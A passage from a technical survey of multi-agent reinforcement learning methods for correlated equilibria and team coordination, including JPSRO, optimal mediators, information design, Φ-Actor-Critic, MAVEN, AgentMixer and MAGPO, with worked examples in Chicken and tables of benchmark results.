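In Chicken, suppose both pools contain only "swerve". The best response is to dare, which gains 1, so both pools add it. The pools now contain every action, and the loop stops at an equilibrium of the whole game. In general, if no policy in the full game improves on $\sigma$, then $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of that game. The loop must end because there are finitely many deterministic policies, but in the worst case it takes exponential time.

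Each agent needs only one best response per round for a coarse correlated equilibrium, but for a correlated equilibrium it needs one for every policy that $\sigma$ might recommend, because a recommendation changes what the agent expects the others to do. A pool can then double every round and reach 2,047 policies after ten. In their experiments on correlated equilibria, Marris and colleagues therefore added only the response with the largest gain for each agent.

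To choose among equilibria, they propose the maximum-Gini equilibrium, which solves

$$\max_{\sigma}\; 1 - \sum_a \sigma(a)^2 \quad \text{subject to the obedience conditions.}$$

The objective, Gini impurity, is highest when all joint policies are equally likely. Exactly one equilibrium maximises it, and standard quadratic programming software can find it. Because the probability is spread widely, new policies have to do well against many opponents. A stricter version makes players lose as much as possible by deviating from their recommended policies. Neither version is designed to maximise reward, as the game of Chicken shows.

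| Rule | Both swerve | One dares | Crash | Payoff for each driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff | 50% | 50% | 0 | 5.25 |
| Maximum Gini | 26% | 59% | 15% | 4.24 |
| Costliest disobedience | 0 | 100% | 0 | 4.50 |

The maximum-Gini equilibrium gives each driver less than the randomised Nash equilibrium does, 4.24 against 4.67.

Marris and colleagues tested JPSRO on three small games with hidden information and computed all best responses exactly. Their gap was the sum of the agents' gains from deviating, not the largest gain, so with three agents it can be up to three times as large as the gap defined earlier. In four-card, three-player Kuhn poker, several versions of JPSRO reduced the gap for coarse correlated equilibria to zero within numerical accuracy.

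In Trade Comm, two players each hold one of three items, send each other one word, and earn a reward only if they then propose compatible trades. Every version that used exact coarse correlated equilibria reached the maximum reward. Most of the older rules for weighting the pool made no progress.

Sheriff is a game of smuggling and bribery in which the best coarse correlated equilibrium is worth much more to the players than the best correlated equilibrium. JPSRO found both. The smuggler gets 13.64 and the sheriff 2.0 in the coarse correlated equilibrium, compared with 0.82 and 0 in the correlated equilibrium. Nearly all the value of the coarse equilibrium therefore depends on the players committing to the mediator's scheme before they see their recommended policies.

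As with regret learning, the agents need to keep all these policies to play the equilibrium, and a mediator has to draw one combination of them for each game.

Marris and colleagues left trained best responses to later work. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) shows how errors in these responses affect the result in two-player zero-sum games. Its method saves data by training both players' responses on the same recorded games, which include some exploratory behaviour. If each response falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon$, and exploration makes up a share $\delta$ of the behaviour, the final policies have a Nash gap of at most

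$$\varepsilon + 2R\delta,$$

where $R$ is the range of payoffs. With $R = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.25. The theorem takes $\varepsilon$ as given, so it doesn't remove the need to know how good the search was.

### A mediator against a deviator

JPSRO finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. In *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) train the mediator to find the best equilibrium. They set up a zero-sum game in which the mediator proposes a scheme and an opponent, the deviator, looks for a profitable way to disobey it.

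Let $\mu$ be the mediator's strategy, $u_0(\mu)$ the objective it should maximise, such as total payoff, and $u_i(\mu)$ what player $i$ earns if everyone obeys. If player $i$ follows a plan $x_i$ of its own instead, it earns $u_i(\mu, x_i)$. The game's value is

$$\max_{\mu}\, \min_{x_1, \dots, x_n}\; u_0(\mu) - \lambda \sum_i \big[u_i(\mu, x_i) - u_i(\mu)\big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the mediator's penalty for each unit that a player could gain by disobeying. In each round of play, a random draw determines whether there is a deviator and, if so, which player it controls. The mediator doesn't observe the result, so it can't behave well only in the rounds that have a deviator.

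In Chicken, a mediator who always tells both drivers to swerve achieves a total payoff of 12, but each driver could gain 1 by going straight, so this scheme scores $12 - 2\lambda$. The best correlated equilibrium scores 10.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mediator prefers always-swerve, which scores 11 but isn't an equilibrium. The best equilibrium scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.75.

In general, nobody knows the necessary $\lambda$ in advance, and it can be large. With two players and $\lambda = 25$, some rewards in the zero-sum game are 100 times the players' own payoffs, and Zhang and colleagues found that neural methods could not handle this range. They therefore propose a second version with a target $\tau$ for the objective. The deviator may check whether the mediator reaches the target or look for a player who gains by disobeying. The mediator can avoid a loss only if some equilibrium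 reaches $\tau$. In Chicken it can do this for $\tau = 10$ but not for $\tau = 11$, and repeatedly halving the interval between them leads to the best value, 10.5. If the original payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the rewards in this version stay between −2 and 2, and locating the best value to within 0.01 takes seven games.

Both versions avoid a problem with regret learning, whose last policies can be far from any equilibrium. After $T$ rounds, the faster algorithm brings the mediator's average strategy to a distance of order $T^{-1/2}$ from the set of optimal equilibria. Another algorithm guarantees a distance of order $T^{-1/4}$ for its latest strategy, so there is no need to store all the earlier ones.

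Zhang and colleagues compared the version with $\lambda$ to a linear program on 23 small games, with game trees of 598 to 1.4 million nodes. Each method had an hour to come within 1 per cent of the payoff range of the best equilibrium. Both worked from the full game tree, so the computed gains from deviating are exact. The table gives some of the times for extensive-form correlated equilibria, and those for the learning method are the fastest over several settings.

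| Game | Nodes | Linear program | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 8,917 | 8 min 18 s | 6 s |
| Liar's dice | 27,622 | Over an hour | Over an hour |
| Battleship | 254,239 | 3 min 40 s | 45 s |
| Sheriff | 712,552 | Over an hour | 3 min 34 s |
| Battleship, larger | 1,420,639 | Over an hour | 10 min 48 s |

The method also finds optimal communication equilibria, in which the mediator collects reports from the players. In theory, these are easier to find, taking polynomial time in the size of the tree, while finding the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium is NP-hard. The correlated equilibrium is harder because the mediator must advise each player without using what other players have revealed, as if it had forgotten that information. The measured times don't always follow the theory. In a version of Leduc poker with 19,981 nodes, learning the communication equilibrium took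 17 seconds, and the correlated equilibrium took over an hour. But in a version of Battleship with 23,839 nodes, the communication equilibrium took nearly five minutes and the correlated equilibrium took less than two seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also used the approach to design auctions, where honest bidding replaces obedience. For an auction with two bidders and two rounds, they computed a design that gives bidders no incentive to lie and earns more than the second-price auctions they compared it with. The design gives an item away 8 per cent of the time, which encourages bidders to spend their budgets earlier.

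A four-round auction was too large for exact calculation, so Zhang and colleagues used the version with a target and trained the best responses with PPO. The design earned about 1.1, while no second-price auction earned more than 1. They estimated the incentive to lie from trained deviations and acknowledge that the estimate may not be exact, but the same neural method closely reproduced the exact results for the small auction.

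### Later work on mediators

In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agents and the mediator use Q-learning and take turns updating. If an agent trains until it stops improving while the others stay fixed, its turn is also a search for a profitable deviation. Updating them all at once usually led to similar solutions.

Yorulmaz and Başar do not assume that the mediator knows the players' payoffs. It sees only the final outcome of each game and can offer payments. It first learns how much the players prefer some continuations to others, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$. It then computes the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium and pays the players to move towards it. After $T$ rounds, the remaining disobedience and the loss in the mediator's objective are of order $T^{-1/4}$, while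 the average payment falls more slowly, as $T^{-1/8}$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the first two fall to 0.1 after 10,000 rounds, and the payment does so after 100 million.

### Training a sender that sees the state

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a sender that sees the full state and a receiver that sees only its own observation and the sender's message. Only the receiver acts, and the two have different rewards. The sender still sees the state after training, so it is a learned version of the mediator who knows the state.

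One test is a standard example in which a professor recommends students to an employer. A third of the students are strong. The employer gets 1 for hiring a strong student and −1 for hiring a weak one, and the professor gets 1 for every hire. If the professor recommends every strong student and a fraction $q$ of the weak ones, the employer obeys as long as

$$\tfrac13 - \tfrac23 q \ge 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q \le \tfrac12.$$

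At $q = 1/2$, the professor earns 2/3 and the employer earns 0. If the professor is completely honest, each earns 1/3. If the employer ignores the letters, it hires nobody and both earn 0.

Training easily ends in that last outcome, because early messages are almost random and the receiver learns to ignore them. Lin and colleagues change the sender's training in two ways. The sender's update takes into account how its messages change the receiver's actions, and a penalty applies when the messages violate an obedience condition. For any two messages $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, the condition is

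$$\sum_s d(s)\,\varphi(\sigma \mid s, o) \sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid o, \sigma) - \pi(a \mid o, \sigma')\big]\, W(s,a) \ge 0.$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs, $\varphi$ is the sender's policy, $\pi$ is the receiver's, and $W(s,a)$ is a network's prediction of the receiver's future reward. The condition requires that, after message $\sigma$, the receiver do at least as well with its usual response to $\sigma$ as with its response to $\sigma'$. The condition also holds when the receiver ignores all messages, because the two responses are then the same and the left side is zero. Lin and colleagues suggest also requiring a positive margin, which gives the receiver more reason to trust the messages.

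In the hiring task, both methods with the obedience penalty reached the best outcome for the professor. Without the penalty, the same two methods ended with no hires. An older method that trains the sender to help the receiver ended with an honest sender. In another task, the receiver moves around a grid of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 squares. It is rewarded for reaching green apples but can't see them, while the sender sees everything and is rewarded only when the receiver reaches a red apple. Taking the receiver's response into account was essential in this task.

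Lin and colleagues judge success mainly by the sender's reward and also report the sum of both rewards. The network's predictions guide training, but the main results do not report a measured gain from deviating. In the hiring task, this gain can be calculated from the learned probabilities. If $q$ were 0.6, for example, the employer would lose 0.067 on average by obeying and could avoid this loss by ignoring the letters. In the grid task, measuring the gain would require training a policy that deviates.

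A receiver that plans ahead could also refuse to act on the messages for a while to force the sender to be more honest. The obedience condition does not rule this out.

### Φ-Actor-Critic

Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, bring a measure of deviation into neural training under partial observation. In their method, Φ-Actor-Critic, each agent acts on its local observation, while a central critic sees the global state and everyone's actions. The critic predicts each agent's future reward $Q_i(s,a)$. A second output predicts the agent's regret for each alternative action $a_i'$:

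$$R_i(s,a)[a_i'] = \max\big\{0,\; Q_i(s, (a_i', a_{-i})) - Q_i(s,a)\big\}.$$

One output estimates what the agent would gain by changing its current action if the other agents kept theirs and everyone then continued as before. The method computes the training target for this output from the critic's own reward predictions, so it never has to replay an episode with a different action.

The policies maximise the sum of all agents' predicted rewards, subject to a limit on each agent's average regret,

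$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert R_i(s,a) \rVert_2\big] \le 0.15,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the Euclidean length of the list of regrets. A penalty for exceeding the limit grows for as long as the agent stays above it. Early in training, the method switches this penalty off and encourages random behaviour, since the critic can't judge actions that nobody has tried. The policies also favour actions that the agent has recently regretted not taking.

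### Testing the penalty on Chicken

A correlated equilibrium requires that no driver gain *on average* after hearing a recommendation. The regret limit instead looks at each joint action separately, discards the cases in which deviating would hurt, and averages only the gains. The result can never be smaller than the gain that the equilibrium condition considers, because

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, x)] \ge \max(0, \mathbb{E}[x]).$$

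In the correlated equilibrium that gives each driver 5.25, a driver told to swerve knows that the other will swerve two times in three. Daring instead would gain 1 two times in three and lose 2 otherwise, which averages to zero. The penalty includes the gain of 1 but not the loss of 2, so it penalises the outcome (6, 6), even though that outcome occurs half the time in a valid correlated equilibrium.

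A driver's regret is 1 if both swerve, 2 if they crash and 0 if only one dares. This gives the following averages.

| Behaviour | Equilibrium gap | Average regret | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best symmetric correlated equilibrium | 0 | 0.50 | 5.25 each |
| Randomised Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.67 | 4.67 each |
| A coin decides who dares | 0 | 0 | 4.50 each |
| The same driver always dares | 0 | 0 | 7 and 2 |
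| Both always swerve | 1 | 1 | 6 each |

Two exact equilibria far exceed the limit of 0.15. If the drivers had a mediator, they could both swerve at most 15 per cent of the time within this limit, and each could earn at most 4.725 on average under a symmetric scheme.

Agents in Φ-Actor-Critic choose their actions independently, without a mediator. If both swerve with the same probability $s$, their average regret is $s^2 + 2(1-s)^2$, which is at least 2/3. In a single round, independent drivers can therefore meet the limit only if one nearly always dares and the other nearly always swerves. In Chicken, the limit thus favours the one-sided outcomes that Lee and colleagues expect it to prevent.

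Average regret is zero only if nobody would want to change their action after seeing what everyone else did. Every joint action that occurs must then be a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, so requiring zero regret allows little of the correlation that private advice makes possible. Some games, such as matching pennies, have no such joint action. In that game, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 otherwise, so the loser would always have done better by choosing the other side.

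The penalty also counts missing information as an incentive to deviate. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for naming a hidden bit. It can only guess, but a critic that has access to the bit computes a regret of 1 whenever the guess is wrong. The average regret is 1/2 even though the agent cannot improve its policy.

Low regret is still informative if the predictions are accurate, because it means the average gain from changing one action is also low. But small gains can add up. A gain of 0.15 at each of 25 steps amounts to 3.75. The average also covers only states that the current policies visit, and a longer deviation may lead to others.

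Lee and colleagues give a convergence argument whose final error includes the limit itself and the critic's largest prediction error in any state. Like Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, the argument applies to the mixture of all policies played during training. The final policies act independently, so any correlated equilibrium they form is also a Nash equilibrium.

### Results in matrix games, particle environments and Harvest

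Lee and colleagues first trained pairs of agents on repeated versions of three small games, each lasting 25 rounds. They report that Φ-Actor-Critic reached the best outcome in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters who cooperate get 4 each. This outcome is an equilibrium because a hunter who switches gets only 3. In Chicken, they report balanced coordination. Drivers who act independently can achieve both balance and low regret by taking turns, but they must then remember whose turn it is.

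The reported outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 3 per round, while defecting against a cooperator gives 5. If the agents know that the game ends after 25 rounds, this is not an equilibrium of any kind discussed here, because either agent can gain 2 by defecting in the last round, when its partner can no longer retaliate. If its partner cooperates unconditionally, an agent can gain 50 by defecting in every round. The outcome is good for both agents, but it does not support the claim that training finds correlated equilibria.

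The next tests use small simulated worlds in which agents move as particles. In these results, "cumulative regret" is a running measure of regret, not the gain from a trained deviation.

| Task | Reward, Φ-Actor-Critic | Reward, MAPPO | Cumulative regret, Φ-Actor-Critic | Cumulative regret, MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover landmarks together | −42.2 | −55.7 | 460 | 988 |
| Adversary, zero-sum | −3.3 | 91.2 | 281 | 5,471 |
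| Tag | 12.6 | 227.7 | 482 | 1,085 |

In the cooperative task, Φ-Actor-Critic got a higher reward than all four methods compared with it. The method with the lowest regret (44) also had the lowest reward (−91.2), so low regret did not mean good teamwork. In the zero-sum task, Lee and colleagues interpret a reward near zero as a sign of equilibrium, but this is weak evidence because a zero-sum game can favour one side even when both play perfectly. Testing for equilibrium would require training new opponents against each side's final policy.

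In the tag task, removing the preference for regretted actions left the reward almost unchanged but raised cumulative regret from 482 to 1,933, with very large differences between runs. Removing the regret limit raised regret only to 510 and lowered the reward from 12.6 to 10.9. Most of the reduction in regret therefore seems to come from how the policies choose actions rather than from the limit.

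Harvest is the largest test. Agents see images of an orchard where apples grow back faster if more apples remain nearby, so greedy picking depletes the supply for everyone. Over five runs, Φ-Actor-Critic averaged a total reward of 134, compared with 117 for MAPPO and 94 for QMIX, another common method. MAPPO's agents shared their reward more equally. On an index that combines total reward and equality, Φ-Actor-Critic scored 99.4 and MAPPO 95.5, a difference smaller than the variation between MAPPO's runs.

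Lee and colleagues also report that the "empirical CE gap" stayed low in Harvest. This gap is the largest regret that the critic predicts during evaluation, and training had pushed the policies to lower the same critic's predictions. A more direct test would freeze all but one agent and train a new policy for that agent from its own observations. In Harvest, this policy could learn to pick greedily for a whole episode while the others hold back, a deviation that the critic's comparison of single actions could easily miss.

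## Experiments that measure team reward

Most experiments on correlated policies don't test whether an agent could gain by deviating. Researchers train agents that share a reward, then report the team's average return or the percentage of battles it wins. A high return doesn't reliably indicate a small equilibrium gap, although it is what the team's user wants.

There is one firm link between the two. When one agent deviates, the result is another joint policy for the same team, and it cannot earn more than $V^*$, the value of the best joint policy. Therefore

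$$\text{gap}(\pi) \le V^* - V^{\pi}.$$

If reward depends only on winning, a team that wins 71 per cent of its battles has a gap of at most 29 percentage points. Researchers can tell from reward alone that a policy is an equilibrium only if the team reaches a known maximum. Below that maximum, a policy with a higher return can have a larger gap. In the climbing game, suppose the column agent always plays Left and the row agent plays Bottom (worth 11) 90 per cent of the time and Top (worth 0) otherwise. They earn 9.9 on average, and the row agent could gain 1.1 by always playing Bottom. The pair (Centre, Middle) earns only 7, but its gap is zero.

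A method can also earn more team reward for reasons unrelated to correlation. It may explore better, use a better network, or give its agents more information when they act. Grouping experiments by what the agents share when they act therefore makes them easier to compare.

### A shared latent variable

QMIX, a common method for teams, learns a utility $q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$ for each agent. A mixing network combines the utilities into $Q$, an estimate of the team's value that never falls when one agent's utility rises. The agents can therefore maximise $Q$ by each choosing the action with the highest utility for that agent. However, a $Q$ with this property cannot represent games in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do.

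*MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The team's reward is 10.4 for (A, A), 0 for (A, B) and (B, A), and 10 for every other pair. After the agents tried all pairs equally often, QMIX estimated the value of (A, A) at 6.08 and (C, C) at 11.87, so its agents would choose C. In games like this, more random exploration can lower the chance that QMIX learns the best action in a given amount of training.

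MAVEN adds a latent variable $z$, which a network draws once per episode after seeing the initial state. All agents receive $z$ and use it in their utilities, so they can try out a joint plan for a whole episode. To stop every $z$ from producing the same behaviour, training rewards the mutual information between $z$ and the trajectory $\tau$,

$$I(z; \tau) = H(z) - H(z \mid \tau),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. This quantity is high if an observer could work out $z$ from what the agents did.

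In a ten-step matrix game, MAVEN's median return over 20 runs was 13, the highest possible, while QMIX stopped at 10. Here $z$ helped the team learn, since the trained team could earn just as much with one fixed value of $z$. Mahajan and colleagues also report large improvements on StarCraft battles. In tasks whose starting state varies, though, $z$ can carry hidden information. In the hidden-bit game, for instance, it could give both agents the bit and raise their reward from 1/2 to 1.

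A signal that carries no such information makes a cleaner test. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give all agents a random vector drawn from a fixed normal distribution at the start of each episode. They motivate the method (SIC) with two cars at a junction, which need a common signal to share the right of way, like the two robots at the narrow door. To keep agents from ignoring the signal, SIC trains another network $U$ to guess it from the state and the joint action, and minimises

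$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log U(z \mid s, a)\big].$$

The loss is low when the agents' actions reveal which signal they saw.

Chen and colleagues prove that agents with the signal can produce every joint policy available to a central controller. Their proof lets each agent's policy depend on the full state, so it does not apply when the state is hidden, as in the hidden-bit game.

The larger set of policies also does not raise the best return of a team that acts alone, for the same reason that shared seeds do not, as explained earlier. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) proves a version of this result for agents that all see the joint history.

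When a team faces opponents, however, it can benefit from being unpredictable. Chen and colleagues found that adding SIC to existing methods improved performance in a multiplayer version of rock-paper-scissors and in a predator-prey game. In the predator-prey game, collisions also happened in more varied positions, which suggests that the agents used the signal to vary their behaviour.

### Other agents' actions

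The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) generates a joint action one agent at a time, and each agent's choice depends on the choices before it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) bases it on the fact that a joint action's advantage splits into a sum:

$$A(s, a) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_j(s, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}, a_j).$$

Each term is what agent $j$'s action adds, given the actions already chosen and averaged over the actions not yet chosen. If every agent in turn picks an action with a positive term, the joint action has a positive advantage. Ten agents with five actions each then consider 50 options in sequence instead of about 9.8 million joint actions. Early agents influence later ones (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*), so the order can matter.

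MAT performed strongly on three benchmarks against MAPPO, which trains independent policies with a central critic, and HAPPO, which updates the agents' policies one after another. But MAT's agents also pool their observations when they act, so a higher return may come from the extra information as well as from the coordinated choice of actions. A variant, MAT-Dec, removes the other agents' actions but keeps their observations.

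### Correlated subteams

Sharing every action becomes costly in a large team. In the subteam method of Chen and colleagues, a different group from SIC's, a graph determines whose actions each agent sees before choosing:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_i \pi_i\big(a_i \mid s, a_{P(i)}\big).$$

Here $P(i)$ is the set of agents with an arrow to agent $i$. The graph contains no cycles, so the agents can choose in some order. Agents in the same subteam all have arrows between them, and there are no arrows between subteams.

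*Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used the same kind of policy, and its convergence proof gave no rate. Chen and colleagues add a rate and a condition under which the result is close to the best possible. The game must nearly split into parts that each depend on the actions of only one subteam $C_k$:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r^k(s, a_{C_k}) + \epsilon_r(s,a), \qquad \mathbb{T}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} T^k(s' \mid s, a_{C_k}) + \epsilon_T(s,a,s').$$

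If $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_T$ now stand for the largest of these errors, then after enough updates some policy in the training run falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\epsilon + 2K\left( \frac{\epsilon_r}{1-\beta} + \frac{\beta S \epsilon_T}{(1-\beta)^2} \right),$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $\beta$ the discount factor. More training makes $\epsilon$ smaller but leaves the rest unchanged. The theorem also requires that every agent see the state, that the algorithm know the exact gradient, and that every policy visit every state with some probability.

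The bound is useful only if the game splits almost perfectly into subteams. With two subteams, 32 states, $\beta = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, even errors of $\epsilon_r = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_T = 0.001$ make the part of the bound that training cannot reduce 11.9, which is more than the 10 that any policy can earn at most.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on a small game in which up to five agents try to match one another's positions. Unusually for this literature, they measured an equilibrium gap as well as reward. They computed the gap by letting a deviating agent use the actions it can see under the graph, so for independent agents it is the Nash gap. The agents converged to an equilibrium under every graph tested, but their rewards differed. With five agents, full correlation and a split into one and four earned the most reward, followed by a split into two and three, and independent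 agents earned the least. The ranking matched the estimated transition errors, but these were at least 0.34 for every split, which is far too large for the bound to explain the result. With three agents, a split into one and two earned slightly less than independent agents.

For larger games, Chen and colleagues form subteams during play by linking agents that are close together, up to a fixed number of links. One test models a communication network in which ten nodes in a grid decide when to transmit. The reward is 0.1 for a successful transmission and −10 for a collision. By the end of training, the agents earned about the same reward however they were linked, but they learned fastest with subteams or full correlation. In another test, with 15 predators chasing prey, agents in subteams did best and fully correlated agents did worst. Fully correlated agents can carry out every policy that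 the others can, so they must have done worst because they are harder to train.

Two further tests used 16 simulated warehouse robots and 40 fighting units, respectively. The agents acted independently, and training grouped them only to estimate values. Grouping agents by distance outperformed both a learned grouping and no grouping. Teams can therefore benefit from grouping agents in training without correlating their actions.

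### AgentMixer's results

AgentMixer's agents share nothing when they act. In the climbing game, Li and colleagues found that AgentMixer and MAT both learned the outcome worth 11, while MAVEN reached it only by chance. Neither agent can gain by deviating from this outcome, because 11 is the maximum. This result is the clearest evidence of an equilibrium in AgentMixer's experiments, though it comes from a game without hidden state.

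A predator-prey test has a similar trap. Catching prey earns 10, but an agent that attempts a capture alone incurs a penalty. MAT earned the most without the penalty, but AgentMixer beat every other method when the penalty was 1. Both results fit the idea that AgentMixer helps agents explore risky joint actions.

Multi-Agent MuJoCo tests agents under much more severe partial observation. It divides the joints of a simulated robot among several agents, and Li and colleagues let each agent observe only its own part of the body. In the Ant tasks, where the legs of a walking robot are separate agents, AgentMixer was the only method that learned to move usefully. Li and colleagues also report that AgentMixer led by statistically significant margins on other robots, based on five runs per method.

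MAT also failed on Ant, although its agents saw the entire body. A policy with that information can do anything that AgentMixer's agents can, so the difference must come partly from how well each method trains, not only from hidden information.

Li and colleagues also tested plain distillation on Ant. The teacher, which saw the full state, performed very well in training, but its students performed badly when they acted on their own observations. The theory of distillation predicts this failure, and Ant is a far larger task than the grid worlds described earlier. The students lacked the teacher's information and had to act independently, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two constraints.

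SMACv2 is a set of StarCraft battles in which each agent controls one unit. It has more randomness than its predecessor, where agents could win some battles by following a fixed schedule and ignoring what they saw. The maps are named after the game's three factions. The table gives the median share of battles won after ten million training steps.

| Map | AgentMixer | MAPPO | MAVEN | MAT | MAT-Dec |
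|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 v 5 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Terran, 5 v 5 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Zerg, 5 v 5 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Protoss, 10 v 10 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Terran, 10 v 10 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Zerg, 10 v 10 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

AgentMixer had the highest win rate on four maps, tied with MAT on another, and had a lower win rate than MAT-Dec on one. Its lead was clearest in the Protoss and Zerg battles with five units. In the two Terran battles, its lead over MAT was smaller than either method's standard deviation.

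Every method trains for the same number of steps, but AgentMixer takes more computing time to complete them. On the Zerg maps with five units, it trained for about 9.2 hours, 1.7 times as long as MAPPO's 5.5 hours. With ten units, it trained for about 16.9 hours, 2.5 times as long as MAPPO's 6.7 hours.

AgentMixer's lead also depends on the type of central network it uses, not just on having one that adjusts local policies. When Li and colleagues replaced the simple layers in this network with an attention mechanism or a hypernetwork (a network that generates another network's weights), the win rate on the five-unit maps fell by 0.08 to 0.18. AgentMixer's lead over the next best method on these maps was 0.08 to 0.15. With attention, its win rate on the Zerg map was 0.49, about the same as MAPPO's.

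### Full state and StarCraft

In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave MAPPO's agents the full state when they acted, and these agents won about as often as agents with only local observations. The researchers conclude that global information is not important for learning in SMACv2, which limits what the StarCraft results can show.

If so, AgentMixer's lead on these maps probably has little to do with the problem its consistency rule addresses, which is that a central policy may rely on information the agents lack. Better exploration or the extra network is a more likely explanation. However, the test shows only that MAPPO could not use the full state. A different method might win more often with the same information.

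### A newer comparison

MAGPO, by a different Li and colleagues from the other group cited here under that name, keeps a central guide close to the local policies. Their comparison covers 43 tasks, with ten runs per task and settings tuned for each method. MAGPO's agents act independently. It beat the other methods with independent agents on 32 tasks, and all the methods, including those whose agents share information, on 20. The comparison does not include AgentMixer, whose agents also act independently.

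One group of tasks rewards unpredictability. Several agents must name numbers that add up to a target, and they earn 2 if they succeed and an opponent fails to guess the first agent's number. If the opponent guesses right, the agents earn 1. The opponent always guesses the number that the first agent has named most often for that target. A shared random seed would help, but the agents do not need one because they all see the step number and can agree in advance to split the target differently at different steps.

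The table gives average returns over 100 steps. Sable is a method like MAT, and also serves as the teacher for plain distillation.

| Task | MAGPO | MAPPO | Plain distillation | MAT | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 10 numbers each | 153 | 156 | 112 | 68 | 154 |
| 5 agents, 20 numbers each | 158 | 143 | 20 | 87 | 48 |

In the smaller task, the students distilled from Sable earned much less reward than a Sable policy can. In the larger task, Sable itself did badly, so the students' poor result was partly due to a weak teacher. MAT's agents saw one another's numbers and could always have completed the sum, yet they earned less reward than MAPPO's independent agents in both tasks. Training may therefore fail to find the better policies that sharing more information makes possible.

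In all 15 tasks in a simulated robotic warehouse, MAGPO scored higher than MAPPO and plain distillation. With four robots in the smallest warehouse, MAGPO scored 31.0, compared with 26.3 for MAPPO, 14.4 for distillation and 43.6 for Sable. MAT or Sable did best in nine of the 15 tasks, so independent action often lowered the score. MAGPO's guide used only the agents' combined observations, and Li and colleagues did not test whether access to the full state would help.

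The StarCraft results are closer. On randomised maps in SMAX, a faster reimplementation of the StarCraft benchmark, MAGPO won 83 per cent of five-unit battles and tuned MAPPO won 76 per cent. With ten units, both won 76 per cent. AgentMixer led MAPPO by 17 to 23 percentage points on the five-unit SMACv2 maps, but its experiments kept the settings that had previously worked best for each baseline. Careful tuning might have narrowed that lead, although the SMAX and SMACv2 figures are not directly comparable because the simulators differ.

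### Do the benchmarks require reasoning about hidden state?

A high return can support claims about partial observation only if the task requires agents to deal with it. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested whether 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks meet this condition. They trained agents with MAPPO and with IPPO, a similar method in which each agent has its own critic. For both methods, they compared policies with memory to policies that see only the current observation, running each ten times.

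Memory counts as useful if it reliably raises the return and also influences the agents' actions. To measure that influence, Tessera and colleagues estimate

$$I(H_i; A_i \mid O_i),$$

the information that agent $i$'s history $H_i$ provides about its action $A_i$ beyond what its current observation $O_i$ provides. Similar measures test whether one agent's observations and history help predict another's action, whether two agents' actions are linked within a step, and whether one agent's past helps predict another's later actions. A scenario passes if the estimate exceeds the average found after shuffling the actions within each episode.

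| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory is useful | Teammate's information predicts actions | Actions linked within a step | Actions linked over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (moving particles) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, randomised maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (simulated robots) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi (card game) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
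| Overcooked (cooking game) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

The agents' histories influenced their actions in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised the return in only 16. Five of the other 21 are the original Overcooked layouts, where agents see everything and don't need memory. The 11 Overcooked V2 layouts are designed to hide information, but memory did not reliably help in any of them. In the robot benchmark's Ant task, memory lowered the return by a median of 1,028 points. Memory may help more in AgentMixer's version of Ant, where each agent sees only its own part of the body.

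On the randomised SMAX maps, which follow the design of SMACv2, memory helped every time, so current observations leave out useful information. This is compatible with the finding that the full state barely helped MAPPO, because agents that remember past observations may be able to infer most of what is hidden.

Agents' actions within a step showed no link on any of these maps. The agents followed product policies and had no shared signal, so the tests do not measure how much StarCraft battles would benefit from the coordination that such a signal provides. If agents with product policies also have no memory, their actions are independent given their current observations, so any measured link must come from estimation error.

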